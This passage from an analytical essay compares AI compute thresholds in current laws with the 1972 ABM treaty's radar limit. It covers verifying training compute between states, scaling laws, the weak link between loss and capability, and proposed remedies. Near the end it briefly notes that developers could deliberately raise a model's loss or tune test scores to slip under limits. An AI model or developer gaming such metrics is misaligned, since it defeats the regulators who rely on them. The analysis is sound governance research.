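The finished model does not show the total either. Anyone who has a copy can count its parameters, but there is no similarly obvious way to find the number of training tokens. Size alone can be misleading. Of the Commission's eight examples, one has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, and another has only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion tokens. The second is less than a sixth of the size but took 1.7 times as much compute.

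The treaty's watt-square-meter product is more like installed computing capacity, measured in operations per second, than total training compute, because the product sets how fast a radar can search. A radar limit written like today's AI laws would have capped the total amount of sky a radar had searched since its owner switched it on, which satellites could not have checked.

Capacity does set an upper bound on training. With the same chips and utilization as before:

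| Chips | Most operations in one year | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 29 days |
| 1 million | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 2.9 days |

A country with only 1,000 such chips could not train a 10²⁶ model in any useful time, so an inspector who was sure of that number would not need to know how the chips had been used. But the same 1,000 chips could train a model above the EU's lower threshold within a year. Once a country has hundreds of thousands of chips for ordinary business, the upper bound implied by its chip count is too high to rule out much.

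Biden's executive order also included a capacity rule. It required reports on computing clusters in a single data center with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second, the rate the 100,000 chips in the example would reach at full speed. Outsiders can look for such a cluster's power supply and cooling equipment. But a limit on each cluster has the same weakness as the treaty's limit on each radar, because a developer can spread the work over several smaller sites. The current laws avoid this gap by adding up the operations behind a model wherever they took place.

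### Checking compute between states

The current laws depend on developers' own figures. A company that notifies the Commission reports its compute to two significant figures and describes how it made the estimate. The Commission can demand information if it has doubts. Rival governments would have no such authority over each other, so a treaty would need another way to check developers' figures.

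*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides verification into locating AI chips, checking that chips in known places are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that the results of model tests are genuine. It uses a limit on training compute as its working example. It suggests that a better agreement might allow dangerous development only after an international body had approved the case for its safety, but the field understands AI safety too poorly to work out what that would involve.

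The fullest proposal comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which draws on existing literature and 18 expert interviews. It covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. An inspector would have to check that the declared work was what the developer said it was, that known data centers did no undeclared work, and that nobody had a hidden data center. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of doing this:

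- Security features inside the chips could keep logs of what the chips did, for confidential analysis.
- Network taps could record the data that chips exchange. Training one model on many chips requires constant traffic between them, so a large undeclared run would be hard to disguise as many small jobs.
- Analog sensors, such as power meters, could show how hard the chips were working. Inspectors would rerun parts of the declared work on computers both sides trusted, and compare the total with what the sensors implied.
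- Whistleblower programs could give staff a safe way to report violations.
- Interviews with staff could turn up inconsistencies.
- Intelligence agencies could look for violations on their own, as they did with Soviet radars.

Each method could in principle verify an agreement without the others, but much of the equipment does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues think that determined states could probably get around the chip-based and sensor-based methods until researchers make substantial progress. The methods that rely on people need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that could choose loyal staff and intimidate the rest.

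Satellite images were the main evidence against Krasnoyarsk, but in this scheme they are only a less robust supplement. They could help search for hidden data centers, but they can't show what a declared one is doing.

The larger the data center, the more accurate the accounting has to be. In the 100,000-chip example, a secret run of 10²⁶ operations would use about 8 percent of a year's operations. An inspector who believed the chips were running at 40 percent utilization when the true figure was 45 would miss 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to train a forbidden model. Baker and colleagues list estimating achievable utilization as an open research problem. By contrast, analysts could misjudge the power of the largest Soviet radars by a factor of a hundred and still determine correctly whether they exceeded the three-million limit.

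*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that arms control has relied on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes before they occur. That is true, but the radar limit didn't depend on detecting harmful outcomes either. It restricted a physical quantity that both sides could estimate, and the number of chips and the electricity they use are physical quantities too. The harder problem is that inspectors would have to measure them inside the data center, over months, while the owner runs secret software on the chips.

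The radar limit could work without consultations about each new radar, because the radars were visible by satellite. A ceiling on training compute would need much more cooperation from the country under inspection, which is why Baker and colleagues strongly emphasize methods that would let inspectors check a developer's models, data and code without being able to copy them.

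## How closely each number tracks the capability it stands for

Engineers derived the search equation from the way radio waves spread, and it gives the same answer for a radar built in 1972 as for one built today. Nobody has derived a comparable equation for AI. Researchers have instead trained models of many sizes and fitted curves to the results. These curves relate training compute to how well a model predicts text, but they don't directly predict whether the model can help someone build a weapon or break into a network.

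### A tenfold increase

Researchers measure prediction by *loss*, the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower loss means better prediction. A model that always gave the right token a probability of about 23 percent would have a loss of 1.48.

Loss falls predictably as developers increase a model's size, data and compute. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the relationship as a power law, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted a well-known version in 2020. A forum post, *a quick note on ai scaling asymptotes*, plots it as

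L = 26.387 / C^0.05

where L is the loss and C the training compute in operations. Ten times the compute divides the loss by 10^0.05, or about 1.12.

| Tenfold increase in | Effect |
|---|---|
| Power-aperture product | Search range grows by 78 percent, or the radar searches ten times as much sky at the same range |
| Training compute | Loss falls by 11 percent; going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, the typical probability given to the right token rises from 23 to 27 percent |

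Returns diminish steeply in both cases, so a small excess over either limit matters little. Training a model with 50 percent more compute lowers its loss by only about 2 percent.

But the AI figures depend on which curve one uses. In its 2022 Chinchilla study, DeepMind fitted a different law, in which loss can't fall below a floor of 1.69. Under that law, ten times the compute shrinks the part of the loss above the floor by about 30 percent. At 10²⁵ operations, little of the loss is above the floor, so the total falls by only about 3 percent. Kaplan's curve drops below 1.69 at around 7 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold. The two teams measured loss on different text, which accounts for some of the gap. Still, the curves are similar over one range of compute but diverge beyond it, where the legal thresholds lie.

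Developers also don't always use compute in the way that lowers loss most. Patel and Han (2026) say in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that companies train their leading models up to 100 times past the Chinchilla optimum, on far more text for the model's size. This makes the models smaller and cheaper to run, but their loss is higher than it could have been with the same compute.

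### From loss to dangerous abilities

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes how training compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. All three correlations are imperfect. On some tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, at least until developers scaled them further. On others, ability seemed to jump while loss improved gradually, partly because people score many tasks as either right or wrong. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

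The radar rule also relied on two steps, using the power-aperture product as a measure of search capability and search capability as a measure of missile defense capability. Only the first step was reliable, since missile defense requires much more than search. But a defense planner who knew a radar's range and search rate could work out how many minutes of warning they gave. Nobody can work out from a loss of 1.32 what a model can do. When OpenAI published the loss of its models in November 2026, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale.

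### Better data and methods

The relationship between compute and capability also changes as developers learn to get more from each operation. Patel and Han measured this change for the years 2019 to 2025. For each year, they took a published recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of training text. They trained models on many combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. Because the models had learned from different text, their losses weren't directly comparable, so Patel and Han scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

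Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent. If their effects multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about 1/44 of the compute required in 2019 for the same score, so efficiency improved by nearly 90 percent a year.

Radars improved in this way too, but by less. In Lewis and Postol's comparison, the TPY-2's lower noise and losses had about the same effect as multiplying its power-aperture product by 3.2. Physics limits how far engineers can reduce noise and losses, but there is no known equivalent limit for training data.

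The factor of 44 may not hold for large models, since it was measured at 10¹⁹ operations, a millionth of the EU's threshold. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which have room to absorb poor material. The recipes may matter more, because many algorithmic improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones, as Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Patel and Han similarly say that model research has mainly made very large runs possible. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a fixed amount of compute achieves more each year, but it only weakly indicates how much more at 10²⁵ operations.

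### Loss and capability come apart

The best recent evidence about large models comes from OpenAI. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed loss as a measure that developers could share and use in common safety standards, and published OpenAI's own record for models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured all the models on the same set of its own computer code, which it had kept out of training. The losses are from the end of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, so they don't reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for solving problems.

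In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the data for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

More compute, better methods, or both might explain the change. Under Kaplan's law, the yearly fall in loss is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the yearly growth in compute. If OpenAI's pretraining compute had been growing fourfold a year, making the line 7.1 times steeper would require growth of nearly 19,000-fold a year, which is out of the question. If it had been growing by only 50% a year, 18-fold growth would be enough, and a company catching up after a delay might manage that for a while. A forum commenter, gw (2026), thinks in *gw's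 Shortform* that roughly this happened, with OpenAI failing to scale up pretraining for two years and the delayed research then arriving all at once. This explanation is plausible and consistent with the chart. Raschka wished for a version with training operations on the horizontal axis, which would be needed to see how closely loss followed compute.

They are more informative about the next link, from loss to capability. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The models still improved greatly, mostly through reinforcement learning and the shift to models that reason at length before they answer. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.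 The scores appear to come from the index kept by the research group Epoch AI, on which the leading models have gained 16.6 points a year, so the gap equals about 16 months of progress.

In 2026 the mismatch reversed. Loss fell much faster than before, while two indexes of capability stayed on their earlier trends. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR's researchers that the mismatch arose because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

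OpenAI's measurements used a small set of code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. He also objected that newer models train on more code, which would make them look better on a test made of code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, checked this second concern on models whose weights anyone can download, and found similar results whether the test text was code, web pages or a mixture.

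Ivanov's main result measures the drift across 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He fitted a line that predicts each model's score on Epoch AI's index from its pretraining loss and release date. For models with equal loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (35 to 75 percent, allowing for error) would have continued even if loss had stopped falling. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' models, whose weights are secret. If it does, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. A cap on pretraining compute would slow it even less, because better data and methods would keep lowering the loss under the cap.

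### Reasoning time and distillation

A developer can also add computing after training. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, or tries many answers and picks the best, which may use far more computing per question than a direct answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) cites a test in which performance kept rising as the computing per question grew 10,000-fold, and concludes that a model below a threshold might come to match models above it. However, an older model such as GPT-4 may not be able to make good use of 100,000 times as much computing. A regulator cannot simply add the extra operations to the total, because they depend on how each customer uses the model.

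Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* found signs of the effect across the industry. Capability began to rise faster at about the time developers turned to reasoning, longer answers and more reinforcement learning. These changes came within a few months of each other, so the data cannot separate their effects. One index showed no acceleration. The new methods may have helped so little there because the test behind it allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

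Radar operators could also detect more distant objects by holding the beam on one spot, but that left less time to search the rest of the sky. The owner of an AI model can avoid this kind of tradeoff by buying more chips and giving every question more computing time.

Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, further weakens the link between compute and capability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists it among the main ways to get comparable capabilities with much less compute, possibly little enough to stay below a threshold. Somebody has to train the large model first, so distillation spreads existing abilities more than it creates new ones. The treaty did not face this problem, because a small radar cannot gain the range of a large one by imitating it.

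### The case for a first filter

Much of this was foreseeable in 2024, when the argument over compute thresholds began. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who argued that the relationship between compute and risk was "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and that fixed thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Heim and Koessler agreed that compute was a very crude proxy for risk, but thought that Hooker had misjudged what the thresholds were for. In their view, a threshold should serve only as an initial filter that picks out a small number of models that deserve attention, and tests of those models then determine what the developer must do. Compute suits this role because a company can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model or its data. A compute threshold also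 exempts small developers, because large training runs are expensive. A company that cuts its compute to avoid the rules ends up with a weaker model, as long as its methods stay the same.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) separates rules about process from rules about substance. A crude threshold is good enough to trigger registration, but regulators need a much better measure to decide whether a company may release a model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise warns against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute.

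Hooker was right about how fast the relationship between compute and capability would change. Heim and Koessler did not expect an abrupt change, and they recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because later training usually took about 1 percent as much. Within a year, o3 had pulled far ahead of GPT-4o, although both had the same pretraining loss. Heim and Koessler had, however, said that compute would become a weaker proxy if pretraining became less important. Their main argument still holds, because a filter only has to include the dangerous models, and the most capable ones still come from companies that use enormous amounts of compute. The argument is weaker for smaller models that gain their abilities through distillation or long reasoning.

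Heim and Koessler also held that, other things being equal, stricter duties should come with a higher threshold. The EU did the opposite, setting a threshold ten times lower than the one in Biden's executive order and imposing more extensive duties. By that principle, the radar ban was a very strict rule to base on a crude proxy. It was tolerable because hardly anyone wanted to build such a radar for a harmless purpose that the exceptions did not cover.

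### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is to revise the number. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests convening an expert panel regularly and letting regulators act quickly on its advice. However, it isn't obvious whether the number should go up or down. Heim and Koessler point out that better methods are a reason to lower it, since the same capability then takes less compute. But chip performance per dollar also doubles about every two years, so a fixed threshold covers more and smaller companies over time, which is a reason to raise it. The radar rule did not provide for scheduled revision of its figure.

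Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how quickly the number of models above fixed thresholds would grow. They projected that the world's AI computing would grow about fourfold a year, assumed what share of it would go to training released models, and divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023.

| Threshold | Models above it, April 2025 | Median forecast | 90 percent range |
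|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | about 30 | 165 by the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 2 | 81 by the end of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| One tenth of the largest training run so far | not given | 14 to 16 new models a year | 6 to 35 |

The counts may be too low because the database includes only notable models. Some of these models would also not fall under the EU's law.

The threshold in the last row is relative, so it moves with the leading models. This keeps a regulator's workload steady. But if the largest training run grows four- or fivefold a year, today's leading model drops out of the category in 17 to 20 months, even though it can still help a criminal as much as it can now. A relative rule therefore works better for monitoring the most advanced models than for controlling a particular ability.

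The Soviets proposed a similar remedy for radars in April 1972, when they offered to use the smallest ABM radar as the ceiling. The negotiators then turned this relative threshold into a fixed number. A ceiling that rose with each new ABM radar would have defeated the treaty's purpose, which was to stop the buildup of such radars.

Regulators can also add a second criterion. Heim and Koessler suggest the number of users, which would cover widely used models whatever their compute. The EU already imposes special duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. But the number of people who use a model is unknown until its release, which is too late to govern training. Revenue, which California uses to decide which companies have the heavier duties, is a better measure of whether a company can afford to comply than of what its model can do. The treaty's second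 criterion was location, which was useful because it affected what a radar could defend, but a model has no location in this sense.

Capability tests come closest to measuring the abilities people fear. But they are slower and more expensive than counting operations, and a developer may be able to change its model's score on a particular test without changing much else, so Heim and Koessler would use compute to choose which models to test. The treaty's equivalent was its ban on testing other radars "in an ABM mode", which covered only what an owner had tried, whereas an AI regulator with access to a model can run the test itself.

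Pachocki proposes that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements instead of compute, and not pass each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. The radar equivalent would have been a limit on detection range against a standard target, which the other side could have checked only by operating the radar. A limit on loss has the advantage of accounting for better data and methods. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), now chief science officer of Anthropic, sees drawbacks. According to Lorica, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Losses are also hard to compare between companies that split text into tokens differently. And a company could raise its loss on purpose. Ivanov gives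 the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite loss but may be as capable as any other.

### Where the analogy fails

AI models differ from radars in the number of builders, the cost of building and the speed of change. In 1972 two governments were building a few large radars, each of which took years. AI models improve within months. Epoch AI lists seven new record scores on its index between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, by models from two companies. The radar negotiation took ten months from the first American figure to the last. In a negotiation that long over AI, the negotiators would have been considering quite different models at the end than at the start.

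Reaching the compute threshold also costs far less than reaching the radar limit. Heim and Koessler put the chip time for a 10²⁵-operation training run at about $7 million in 2024. Johnson estimates that a radar at the treaty's limit, such as the MSR, cost at least $150 million in 1970 dollars. Hundreds of companies could therefore afford the training run, whereas building such a radar was a decision for a government.

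A country that wanted a second radar had to pay for another building, transmitter and antenna, whereas a second copy of an AI model needs only storage and chips. If the developer publishes the weights, other people can run copies anywhere and train them further, typically using less than 1 percent of the original compute. The figure the regulator recorded for the original model stays the same however many copies there are.
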